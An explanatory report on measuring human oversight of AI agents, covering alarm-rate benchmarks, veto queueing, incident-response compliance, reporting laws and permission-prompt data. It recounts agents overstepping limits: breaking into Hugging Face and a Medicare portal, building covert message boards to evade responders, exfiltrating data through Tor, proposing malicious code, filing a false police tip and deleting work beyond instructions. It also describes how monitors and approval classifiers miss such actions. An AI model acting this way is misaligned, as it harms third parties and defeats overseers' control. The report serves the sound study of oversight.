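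The predictive value of alerts affects whether people take them seriously, but it does not give people more time to respond. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton et al. varied the share of alarms that mattered and how fast alarms appeared. Only the speed affected how well participants detected the important alarms.

### Benchmarks from process plants

Three documents guide alarm management in refineries, chemical plants and similar facilities. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, first published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The International Society of Automation (ISA) followed in 2009 with the American standard ISA-18.2, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted as IEC 62682. The table gives their main benchmarks for one operator, as reported in the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), Emerson's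 *Alarm Management by Numbers* and *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* by Hollifield, a member of the ISA committee.

| Measure | Target | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | About 150 | About 300 |
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | About 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 | 20 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Under 1% | 5% |
| Time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | 2.5% |

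The daily figures are the ten-minute figures multiplied by 144 and rounded up. They are based on the assumption that an operator needs about ten minutes to find the cause of an alarm, correct it and see the plant recover. Hollifield points out that the time needed depends on the alarm. An operator can deal with several stopped-pump alarms in ten minutes because the remedy is obvious. A high level in a tank with three inlets and three outlets has so many possible causes that a few such alarms could take an hour.

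A flood begins when more than 10 alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the count falls below five. A ten-minute period with seven alarms therefore counts as part of the flood if it follows one with 30.

Operators at an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998 received 300 to 400 alarms a day, slightly above the upper limit, and routinely ignored them. HPOG's *Alarm handling* adds that one incident there produced 8,500 alarms, at 12 a minute for almost 12 hours.

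The IChemE Safety Centre took its figures from the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 and the third edition of EEMUA 191. EEMUA has since published a fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), and IEC published the second edition of IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). The current American standard is still ISA-18.2, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016). ISA was starting work on a revision in December 2022, but its publication news from mid-2026 lists no new edition.

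### What a daily average hides

The limit on ten-minute periods is a percentile target. If fewer than 1% of periods have more than 10 alarms, the 99th percentile is at most 10 alarms per period.

Suppose two plants each have 144 alarms a day. One gets a single alarm every ten minutes. The other gets 30 alarms in each of four ten-minute periods, and its remaining 24 alarms arrive one at a time. Both plants meet the daily benchmark, but the second misses the 1% target because 4 of its 144 periods (2.8%) have more than 10 alarms.

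An alarm system can pass both tests despite short floods. Hollifield describes a week that averaged 138 alarms a day but included one flood of 118 alarms in 40 minutes and another of 134 in 30 minutes. Hollifield counts alarms above 10 per ten minutes as probably missed, for a total of 182. The two floods filled only about seven of the week's 1,008 ten-minute periods, or 0.7%.

Over a 30-day month, the 1% target allows 43 ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms, or about seven hours, and does not limit the number of alarms in each period. The last 11 minutes at Milford Haven would have counted as two or three of these periods, so a plant also needs to track the number of alarms in its worst ten minutes.

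Few plants have kept that peak low. Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, collected monthly data from 37 operator consoles, mostly in North America. About a third averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes, and roughly another quarter averaged between one and two. Yet every console had at least one ten-minute period with more than 10 alarms, and 24 had at least one with more than 100. The industry as a whole probably did worse, because the companies had data more readily available for their better consoles.

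### How good is the evidence for the numbers?

EEMUA's guidance grew out of a survey for HSE published in 1998. *Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods* (Guy, 2016) reports that operators in the survey typically received an alarm every two minutes in steady operation, which was hard to cope with for long, while 10 an hour was "generally seen as acceptable". Ten an hour is 240 a day, between the two daily benchmarks. The finding describes what people in the industry considered tolerable, not how many alarms operators handled correctly.

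The limit of 10 alarms in ten minutes has somewhat better support. Researchers watched videos of operators dealing with upsets in simulator training and estimated that an alarm took 49 seconds to handle on average. Under a guideline from earlier work on mental workload, people should be busy no more than 80% of the time. Dividing 49 seconds by 0.8 gives 61 seconds per alarm, or about 10 alarms in ten minutes.

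Louisiana State University tested the benchmarks in two experiments for the Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of plant companies and automation vendors. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes both. In the first, students ran a simulated pipeline for ten minutes at a time. They responded equally fast whether they had 1, 2, 5 or 10 alarms, but more slowly with 20. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, which appears to report the same experiment, recommends no more than one alarm a minute.

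The second experiment tested refinery operators and pipeline controllers for an hour at 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. They took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. A queue began to form at the highest rate, as expected, since 30 alarms at 26 seconds each take 13 minutes to handle. The professionals kept up with the important alarms by spending less time on low-priority ones. When they repeated part of the students' test, they were about twice as fast as the students at 20 alarms per ten minutes but no faster at 10, so performance on a calm shift may not predict which operators would cope in an emergency.

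Neither experiment supports the figures of 150 and 300 alarms a day. No participant worked a whole shift, and the students' performance did not decline between 1 and 10 alarms per ten minutes. The professionals' test also left out the monitoring, phone calls and paperwork that fill an operator's day. Chemical Processing calls the benchmarks conservative but adds that an alarm rate means little without knowing the operator's other duties. Companies in the console study complained that EEMUA's figures ignored a plant's size and level of automation. The IChemE Safety Centre advises anyone outside large plants with central control rooms to recalibrate the figures.

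### The payments supervisor's queue

EEMUA also has a formula for workload, which Guy gives as the average alarm rate multiplied by the average time per alarm. The formula is easier to apply to other kinds of work than a fixed number of alarms.

At the lenient threshold, the payments supervisor receives 109 alerts a day. Suppose each takes two minutes in all. The supervisor usually decides within the first half-minute and spends the rest recording the reason and informing colleagues. The share of the day spent on alerts, which queueing theory calls utilisation and writes as ρ, is:

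ρ = 109 × 2 ÷ 1,440 minutes = 15%

If alerts arrive at random times around the clock, 15% of them arrive while the supervisor is busy with another. The average wait, W, has two parts. With probability ρ, an alert finds another in progress, which on average is half finished and has one minute left. The alert also waits for any others ahead of it in the queue, which adds ρ × W. So:

W = ρ × 1 minute + ρ × W, which gives W = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × 1 minute = 11 seconds

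The 11-second average wait is misleading because 85% of alerts don't wait. The rest wait about 71 seconds on average, longer than the 55-second veto window. About 9% of all alerts are still waiting when the window closes, and the supervisor starts others in time but finishes too late. Together, these cases raise the share of late vetoes from 4.6% to about 16%.

The company's 109 alerts a day are well within the industrial benchmark of 150, but that does not guarantee that one operator can handle them. A plant operator can often let an alarm wait for a few minutes. HSE advises setting each alarm early enough for the operator to respond before conditions get worse, but a 60-second hold leaves no such margin.

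The easiest remedy is to let the supervisor put the paperwork aside whenever a new alert arrives. Only the decision, which takes 24 seconds on average, then blocks the next alert. Decisions alone take up 3% of the supervisor's time, and about 5% of vetoes are late. The supervisor would still have to finish the paperwork later, and frequent interruptions might cause mistakes.

### More systems and sudden bursts

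The next table shows what happens if the supervisor takes on more payment systems of the same size and handles each alert from start to finish.

| Systems | Alerts per day | Time busy | Average wait | Alerts still waiting after 55 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 15% | 11 seconds | 9% |
| 2 | 218 | 30% | 26 seconds | 20% |
| 3 | 327 | 45% | 50 seconds | 33% |
| 6 | 654 | 91% | 10 minutes | 86% |

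With three systems, the supervisor is free more than half the time, yet a third of the alerts expire before anyone looks at them. Adding a seventh system pushes utilisation past 100%, and the queue then grows without limit. A manager who kept assigning systems until the supervisor looked fully occupied would lose control of the payments long before reaching that point.

These waits are underestimates because the calculation treats every alert as taking exactly two minutes. If handling times varied as much as the veto times do (σ = 0.6), the average wait would be 43% longer. A heavy load may also increase the variation. *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory*, a study of nuclear plant operators, cites research in which people with more alarms differed more in how they carried out their tasks.

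The alert rate also depends on how payments are spread over the day. If the agent made all its payments in an eight-hour working day, the 109 alerts from a single system would arrive at 2.3 per ten minutes, the same rate as alerts from three systems spread over 24 hours. This exceeds the upper limit of 2, although the daily count would still seem acceptable.

Bursts of alerts do the most damage. If a fraudster changes a supplier's bank details and the agent pays 12 of that supplier's invoices at once, the monitor flags all 12. Even a supervisor who postpones all paperwork needs 24 seconds for each decision, so the first two cancellations take effect after 24 and 48 seconds, but the third, after 72, is too late. Ten of the 12 payments go through. The day's total is 121 alerts, which is below 150. Only one of the day's 144 ten-minute periods has more than 10 alerts, so this could happen every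 day without breaching the 1% target.

If the alerts were independent, fewer than one in a billion ten-minute periods would contain more than 10 of them. A burst therefore almost always has a common cause. For example, an unexpected pump shutdown in a process plant can set off separate alarms for the pump, low flow and pressure, as Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* explains.

A second supervisor helps much more with random arrivals than with bursts. With random arrivals from one system, both supervisors would be busy for only about 1% of alerts, but in the burst they would still stop only four of the 12 fraudulent payments. Having the software combine alerts about the same supplier into one, with a single button that cancels all the payments, would be better. Industrial plants similarly suppress the alarms that are bound to follow a shutdown. The grouping rule needs testing,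 because a bad one could hide an unrelated forgery among a dozen duplicates.

Plants also reduce the everyday load by fixing the alarms that sound most often. Hollifield reports that 10 to 30 alarms commonly produce 60% to 80% of the total. Many of these switch on and off because a reading hovers around its limit. The payments company could check whether a few suppliers with unusual invoices cause most of its false alerts.

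Neither change guarantees that the supervisor reaches every alert in time. To guarantee that, the software would have to hold each flagged payment until the supervisor opened the alert, and only then start the 55-second countdown. A burst of alerts would then delay payments instead of letting bad ones through, but harmless payments could wait for hours if the supervisor was away.

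## What does incident response compliance measure?

Incident response compliance measures how often staff complete all the required steps on time after an incident. For example, when a burst of alerts lets ten fraudulent payments through, it is too late for a veto. The company's staff have to stop the agent from paying more forged invoices, tell the bank and the supplier, try to get the money back and find out what went wrong.

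### Stages and their clocks

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), a study of automated incident response, describes the field's main standards, NIST SP 800-61 and ISO/IEC 27035, as a sequence of detection, response, recovery and improvement. Dividing this sequence into smaller stages is more useful for measuring times.

| Stage | Clock starts when | Clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The first bad action begins | A person or a monitor notices it |
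| Declaration | Someone or something has noticed it | A person with authority calls it an incident |
| Containment | Someone or something has noticed it | The harm can no longer spread |
| Notification | The organisation becomes aware of the incident | Those affected, and any authority concerned, know about it |
| Recovery | The harm can no longer spread | Normal service runs again and staff have repaired the damage |
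| Review | The harm can no longer spread | Staff have found the cause and acted on it |

Declaring an incident is easy to overlook because it takes only a moment, but most of the later steps depend on it. OpenAI received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced the activity to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, and that the on-call staff then decided the evaluation did not need to stop. A team inside the company had seen an agent use the same message board a month earlier. The activity had been detected, at least in part, but nobody treated it as an incident that called for containment.

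The same case shows what can happen when service is restored before the incident is reviewed. Raftari recounts that the agents' activity eventually caused an outage of Artifactory, the server on which they had built their message board. Responders removed the compromised installation and revoked its credentials, and the evaluations resumed before anyone had connected the warning signs. The agents then made a new message board out of directory names on the rebuilt server. If recovery had been timed only until the server was running again, it would have been recorded as successful.

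Reviews are the hardest stage to set a time limit for. After its own incidents, Anthropic hired METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to run an outside investigation for an initial eight weeks, but said METR could take as long as it needed. That seems sensible, since a strict deadline would reward reviewers for settling on the first plausible cause. An organisation can reasonably set a time limit for preserving the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request.

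### The compliance fraction

Compliance is a simple fraction:

compliance = incidents with every required step on time ÷ incidents whose deadlines have all passed

Recent incidents may still be open when a company reports its compliance. If the review has an eight-week limit, the company cannot yet score an incident from last week and should leave it for the next report.

Suppose the payments company had 20 incidents last year and handled 18 of them on time. Its compliance is 90%, but 20 incidents are not many. Wilson's formula, a standard way to calculate an interval for a proportion p from n cases, is:

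[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

With p = 0.9, n = 20 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The company therefore cannot tell whether its staff would meet a 90% target in the long run. It would need 29 incidents in a row without a late step to show with 95% confidence that they would, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. At 20 incidents a year, that takes almost a year and a half.

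Counting steps instead of incidents gives a higher compliance rate. Twenty incidents with six required steps each make 120 steps. If one step was late in each of the two noncompliant incidents, 118 of the 120 steps, or 98%, were on time.

The definition of an incident has an even larger effect. The company might also count every bad payment that the supervisor cancelled in time. If this adds 80 minor incidents, all handled correctly, compliance rises to 98 ÷ 100 = 98%, although staff handle serious incidents no better than before. Reporting compliance separately for each severity level avoids the problem, provided the company sets the levels in advance and does not reclassify incidents to meet a target.

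Companies disagree about what counts as a reportable incident. In May 2026, Google's Gemini gained access to the systems of three real organisations during a security test. According to Raftari, Google reportedly did not disclose this publicly at first because it judged that the organisations had not been harmed. Google might have nothing to report under a rule based on harm, but it would have three incidents to report under a rule based on unauthorised access.

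### Incidents that nobody has noticed

Compliance figures, like veto times, leave out undetected incidents. Detecting an incident late does not necessarily lower compliance, as an extension of the example shows.

Suppose the company's rule is that staff must tell the supplier within 72 hours of discovering a bad payment. In 4 of the 18 compliant cases, staff discovered the payment more than 72 hours after the agent made it. At the end of the year, an audit finds five more bad payments, all several months old, and staff tell the suppliers the next day.

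| | Clock starts at discovery | Clock starts at the bad payment |
|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 18 of 20 (90%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| After the audit | 23 of 25 (92%) | 14 of 25 (56%) |

The audit found that the company had missed a fifth of its incidents. Even so, compliance rose when measured from discovery, though it fell by 14 points when measured from the bad payment.

As with time-to-veto, starting the clock when an incident is discovered measures how people respond, while starting it when the incident occurs also counts slow detection. But starting at occurrence penalises a company for auditing its old records, because every old incident it finds is already late. Publishing the time to detection alongside compliance measured from discovery avoids having to choose between the two.

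The company can also estimate how many incidents are still missing if it has two independent ways of finding them. Suppose the monitor found 16 of the original 20, suppliers' complaints revealed 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The monitor caught 6 of the 10 incidents known from complaints, so if those 10 are a fair sample, it catches about 60% of all incidents. The true total is then 16 ÷ 0.6, or about 27, which means about seven were still missing before the audit, which found five.

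Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. Its weakness is that it assumes the monitor and the supplier detect incidents independently. A subtle forgery that fools the monitor may well fool the supplier too, in which case more incidents are missing than the method estimates.

### Legal deadlines for reporting

Several laws and codes now limit how long a company may take to report an incident involving AI or automated vehicles.

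| Rule | Status | Time limit | Clock starts when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Tied to the high-risk rules, which start in December 2027 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The provider, or in some cases the user organisation, becomes aware of the incident |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | In use since August 2025 | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement |
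| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| US road-safety agency's Standing General Order, third amendment | In effect since June 2025 | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for lesser ones | The company receives notice of the crash |

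Article 73 covers "serious incidents": deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link with its AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than the deadline in the table. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

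The code of practice is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its five-day limit is for serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that Article 73 does not list. Companies that sign also agree to send updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Most of the other rules concentrate on the first notification.

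California's law has a narrower scope. A "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or a catastrophic risk. The term also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

All five clocks start after detection, so a company that takes a year to notice an incident and a day to report it complies with every one of them. The rules also differ in how long they let a company delay the start. "Determines that an incident has occurred" could mean the end of an internal investigation, which may take weeks. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's order allows the least delay. It counts media reports and unverified allegations as notice, so a carmaker cannot delay the clock by waiting for its own engineers to confirm a crash.

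### Three incidents from the summer of 2026

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. During an internal test, it had been trying to answer a research question about medical spending. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. On 25 July, agents being tested at AISI began the unsanctioned actions described earlier.

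| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad action | 19 June | 18 July | From 25 July |
| Developer or tester noticed | By 12 August | 28 September | 28 July |
| Affected organisation told | 10 September | 7 October | Before AISI published its account |
| From action to detection | Up to 54 days | 72 days | 3 days |
| From detection to notification | At least 29 days | 9 days | – |

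The Medicare dates come from government documents that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order. OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, a search it began after the Hugging Face incident. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*, OpenAI said it took a further month to tell anyone because it was "validating and investigating the facts".

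When OpenAI did write, it used a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the email almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. A compliance record would probably measure notification time only up to when OpenAI sent the email. The delay in reading it mattered because, until then, the agency had no reason to look for a flaw that anyone else could have exploited.

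The first notice also differed from OpenAI's later account. The email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys). But OpenAI's statement at the end of September, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces at length, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Early reports are often wrong in some detail, which is why the European rules allow for a preliminary one. But a mistaken report counts the same as a correct one in a compliance figure.

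OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better. Both OpenAI and the government failed to notice the break-in, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's inquiry would also examine why its own systems had missed it (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

The false tip that Anthropic's Claude submitted to a Philadelphia crime website did little damage. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. They had not known of it until Anthropic called. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut down the automated test responsible and added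 a validation step for future tests. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic groups this kind of case with others, such as getting around a fee or a token to reach restricted data, and judges that all had minimal real-world impact. Some involved US government websites. According to the Khaleej Times, White House officials responded that notifying them of such incidents and fixing the cause was "not optional".

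The two companies' totals are almost the same, at 83 days from the break-in to the email and 81 from the tip to the call. But under a 15-day limit that starts at discovery, Anthropic would have been on time and OpenAI two weeks late. Under a 72-hour limit, both would have been late, unless OpenAI could argue that it had not "determined" anything until it finished its month of validation. These comparisons are hypothetical. Neither incident injured anyone, so California's law probably did not require a report of either. The European code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches is closer to the Medicare case, but it is unclear whether it covers a model that breaks into an agency outside the EU during internal testing.

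AISI, by contrast, contained its incident within an hour of the alert. Monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, and the evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a public software project. AISI then declared an incident, stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to its most capable models.

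AISI sensibly contained the incident before it knew its full extent, then reviewed all 122 runs over the following hours and days. It worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had contacted.

The one-hour figure covers only containment. One of the project's maintainers, not AISI, refused the malicious code. If AISI's only target had been containment within an hour of the alert, its compliance for the incident would have been 100%.

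### Why mean times mislead

Many software companies track mean time to resolve (MTTR), the average duration of all their incidents. A falling MTTR is supposed to show that their response is improving.

Štěpán Davidovič, an engineer at Google, tested MTTR in *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021). He took incident durations from three internet companies and randomly split each company's incidents into two groups. He then shortened every incident in one group by 10%, to simulate a tool that always worked, and compared the groups' mean durations. Over many repetitions, the group with the tool had the longer mean in 38% of runs for one company, 40% for another and 20% for the third. A manager who relied on MTTR would often have concluded that the tool made incidents longer.

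A rough calculation shows why. Suppose durations are lognormal with σ = 1, so that they vary more than the veto times in the earlier example. The standard deviation of a single duration is then √(e − 1) = 1.31 times the mean. With 20 incidents a quarter, chance alone moves the quarterly mean by about 1.31 ÷ √20 = 29%. A comparison between two quarters contains the error of both:

√(0.29² + (0.9 × 0.29)²) = 0.39

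A real improvement of 10% is about one-fourth of this 39% error, so the measured mean will still get worse about 40% of the time. The company would need about 2,400 incidents in each quarter to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement with an ordinary significance test.

The 2021 report from the VOID, a public database of software incident reports, reached a similar conclusion about MTTR because incident durations, like veto times, had a long tail of slow cases that distorted the mean. The 2022 report added that duration had little or no relationship with severity. A minor fault may last longer than a disaster because nobody hurried to fix it.

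A compliance percentage is less sensitive to extreme incidents than a mean. One extreme incident can double a mean, but it can change compliance among 20 incidents by at most 5 percentage points. The percentage is still uncertain when there are few incidents, as the interval from 70% to 97% shows.

Mean times are still worth keeping for some purposes. When harm grows in proportion to time, as when a company loses a fixed sum for every hour of downtime, the total loss depends on the mean, not the median. Large differences are also clear despite the noise, so it doesn't take 2,400 incidents to see that containing an agent within an hour is better than finding out after 54 days. Calculating a mean also requires staff to record when each stage began and ended, which gives reviewers the timeline they need. The main misuse is treating small quarterly changes as progress or decline.

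For a team with few incidents, publishing the individual times for each stage, as in the table of the three cases, makes more sense than averaging them. Unannounced stop drills can add cases for containment but hardly any for detection, because the organisers know where to look.

### Response times inside agent software

Mean times are more informative when there are many similar incidents, which software can produce in a laboratory. Xiao and colleagues built AIR, a system that lets an AI agent respond to its own incidents. A developer writes rules in plain language. Each rule specifies the tool that triggers it, what counts as an incident and how to respond. For example, if the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, it should delete the copy and check that no other sensitive files are exposed.

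After every step that uses the named tool, the agent checks whether the incident has occurred. If so, it carries out the remedy, abandons its original task and writes a new rule to block similar plans. The researchers tested this on agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 and timed each part.

| Type of agent | Checking whether an incident occurred | Containment and recovery | Writing a rule against a repeat |
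|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 6.9 s | 10.5 s | 49.3 s |
| Handles objects in a simulated home | 8.6 s | 22.2 s | 94.0 s |
| Uses a web browser | 11.7 s | 25.9 s | 36.3 s |

Checking and remedy together took 17 to 38 seconds on average. That would fit within the payments company's 60-second hold, but the averages do not show how often a response would take longer than 60 seconds.

AIR detected about 96% of the incidents that the coding agent caused, 94% of the incidents in the browser and all 143 in the simulated home. It raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks. But with so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as 3.5%, which would mean about 350 false alarms a day among 10,000 payments. The checks also made harmless tasks take 40% to 44% longer.

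AIR's success rate for the coding agent depends heavily on the denominator. AIR repaired the damage in all 122 incidents that Xiao and colleagues considered repairable. But the agent caused 567 incidents in total, and the other 445 were of kinds they classed as irreversible, such as posting sensitive files online. For those, AIR could at best prevent a repetition. Repair therefore succeeded in 100% of the incidents scored but only 22% of all incidents.

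Xiao and colleagues warn against comparing the seconds they report for AIR with the days or months that companies report for security breaches. They time AIR from when a rule is triggered, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic spent most of their time discovering that something had happened. Xiao and colleagues also wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they were testing. When a language model wrote the rules from a few examples instead, detection ranged from 85% to 96%, and some of the remedies were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file.

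AIR also relies on the agent to judge its own actions, and an agent that misunderstood a task may also misunderstand the check. The researchers suggest passing low-confidence cases to a person, but the response then takes as long as that person needs.

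## What do the indicators show about people supervising AI agents?

Most published figures on people supervising AI agents come from programming. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents that edit files, run commands and fetch web pages for a programmer. A command can delete a folder within milliseconds, before anyone could read an alert, so these agents often ask for permission first. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) uses the term "checkpoint" for a pause in which the agent waits for a person to give permission or answer a question.

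Unlike a plant alarm, which sounds when a measurement looks wrong, a permission prompt appears when an agent's action belongs to a certain category, such as commands that use the network. Most prompts therefore concern harmless actions. The person answering them is usually the one who wants the job finished, and may have several agents running at once. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes one engineer who had started 2,425 Claude Code sessions since December 2025.

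### Before, during and after an action

A person can approve an action beforehand, interrupt a run or review it afterwards. The indicators need a separate definition for each arrangement.

| | Approval before an action | Interruption during a run | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-veto | From the request to the refusal, while the agent waits | From the alert to the confirmed stop | From the end of the run until someone reverses the action, if that is possible |
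| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless actions that trigger a request | Share of harmless runs that the monitor flags | Share of harmless runs that the monitor sends for review |
| Missed bad action | A person approves it, or the agent never asks | The run finishes before anyone stops it | The reviewer passes it, or nobody reviews it |
| Incident response compliance | Share of wrongly approved actions that staff contain and report on time | Share of stopped runs whose effects staff check and repair on time | Share of bad runs that staff review, repair and report on time |

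When a person must approve an agent's actions before they run, a very fast "yes" is more worrying than a slow answer, because nobody can read a long command in half a second. The failure measure should be the number of dangerous actions that someone approved. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control, and the same applies to an approve button.

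People who supervise an agent by interrupting it can step in only while it is working. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a set of notes on an Anthropic study, gives the median turn in Claude Code as 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. In the longest turns, an early mistake could go unnoticed for most of an hour.

### What people approve and what they miss

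Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. These figures do not prove that users are careless, because a perfect supervisor would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in a thousand were dangerous.

Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently read some requests. Many of those rejections may be about design choices rather than danger.

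To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text was dangerous. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about the permission prompts. They refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%.

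Anthropic ran the same commands through its automated classifier, which blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%. The testers stopped only 6 commands that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation for the drop. Part of it could also come from differences in which testers reached 50 prompts, since those who approve everything quickly may get through more.

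This result is much worse than the chemical-plant experiments would suggest, since participants there usually checked alarms when they could. But those students knew how often faults occurred, while Anthropic's testers had no particular reason to expect a dangerous command and were working on someone else's code, where a disaster would not have affected them. Anthropic was also promoting the classifier when it published the comparison, and it did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. The 13.6% figure is good evidence that unprepared people can miss obvious dangers, but it is a poor estimate of how many an engineer would miss on a live database.

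If the payments supervisor did equally badly, they would stop only about one of the nine bad payments the monitor flags each day, no matter how short the time-to-veto was.

Many users also bypass permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. The approval rate doesn't include actions that users let the agent take without asking.

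Experienced users let Claude Code approve its own actions more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more. According to the jc-aiwiki notes, new users let it approve all its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. In The Greek Courier's reprint of the Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users interrupted 5% of turns after about 10 sessions and around 9% with more experience.

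Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as stepping in when something seems unusual. That may be right, but approval settings could also explain the interruptions. Users who have switched off approval prompts can't redirect the agent by refusing an action, so they have to interrupt it. Interruptions may also just add information that the agent lacked. Calculating a hit rate from the 9% interruption rate would require knowing which turns needed stopping.

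### Automated approval

Both companies now offer a second AI model that answers permission requests in the user's place. In Anthropic's version, called auto mode, a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead to a bad decision. A quick filter passes most actions, and a slower step rechecks the ones it flags.

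The slower step greatly reduces false alarms. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two steps together blocked 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The dangerous actions were real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, for example by deleting something that seemed to be in the way. The tests included only 52 such actions, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

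In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" work may not have agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Such a mistake doesn't require harmful intent, and a tired person could easily make it too.

OpenAI's equivalent is Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions. The agent takes 9,280 of them inside a sandbox, a restricted area in which it may act freely. Without Auto-review, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. Auto-review approves 713 and rejects 7. In 4 of those 7 cases the agent finds a safer method by itself, which leaves 3 requests for the user to answer. If each request took 20 seconds, the user's work would fall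 from four hours to one minute.

| | Anthropic's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Other dangers missed | 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 0.7% of synthetic attacks through planted instructions |

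The table does not show which product is better. OpenAI's 0.9% counts only requests to leave the sandbox; across all actions, the figure is 0.07%. OpenAI also treated users' approvals as correct. If users approve dangerous commands as readily as Anthropic's testers did, some of the 0.9% may have been dangerous commands that were rightly caught.

A false alarm matters less with AI agents than in a control room, because the agent can usually try again without a person's attention. Claude Code notifies a person about blocked actions only after three in a row or 20 in a session, unless Claude asks sooner.

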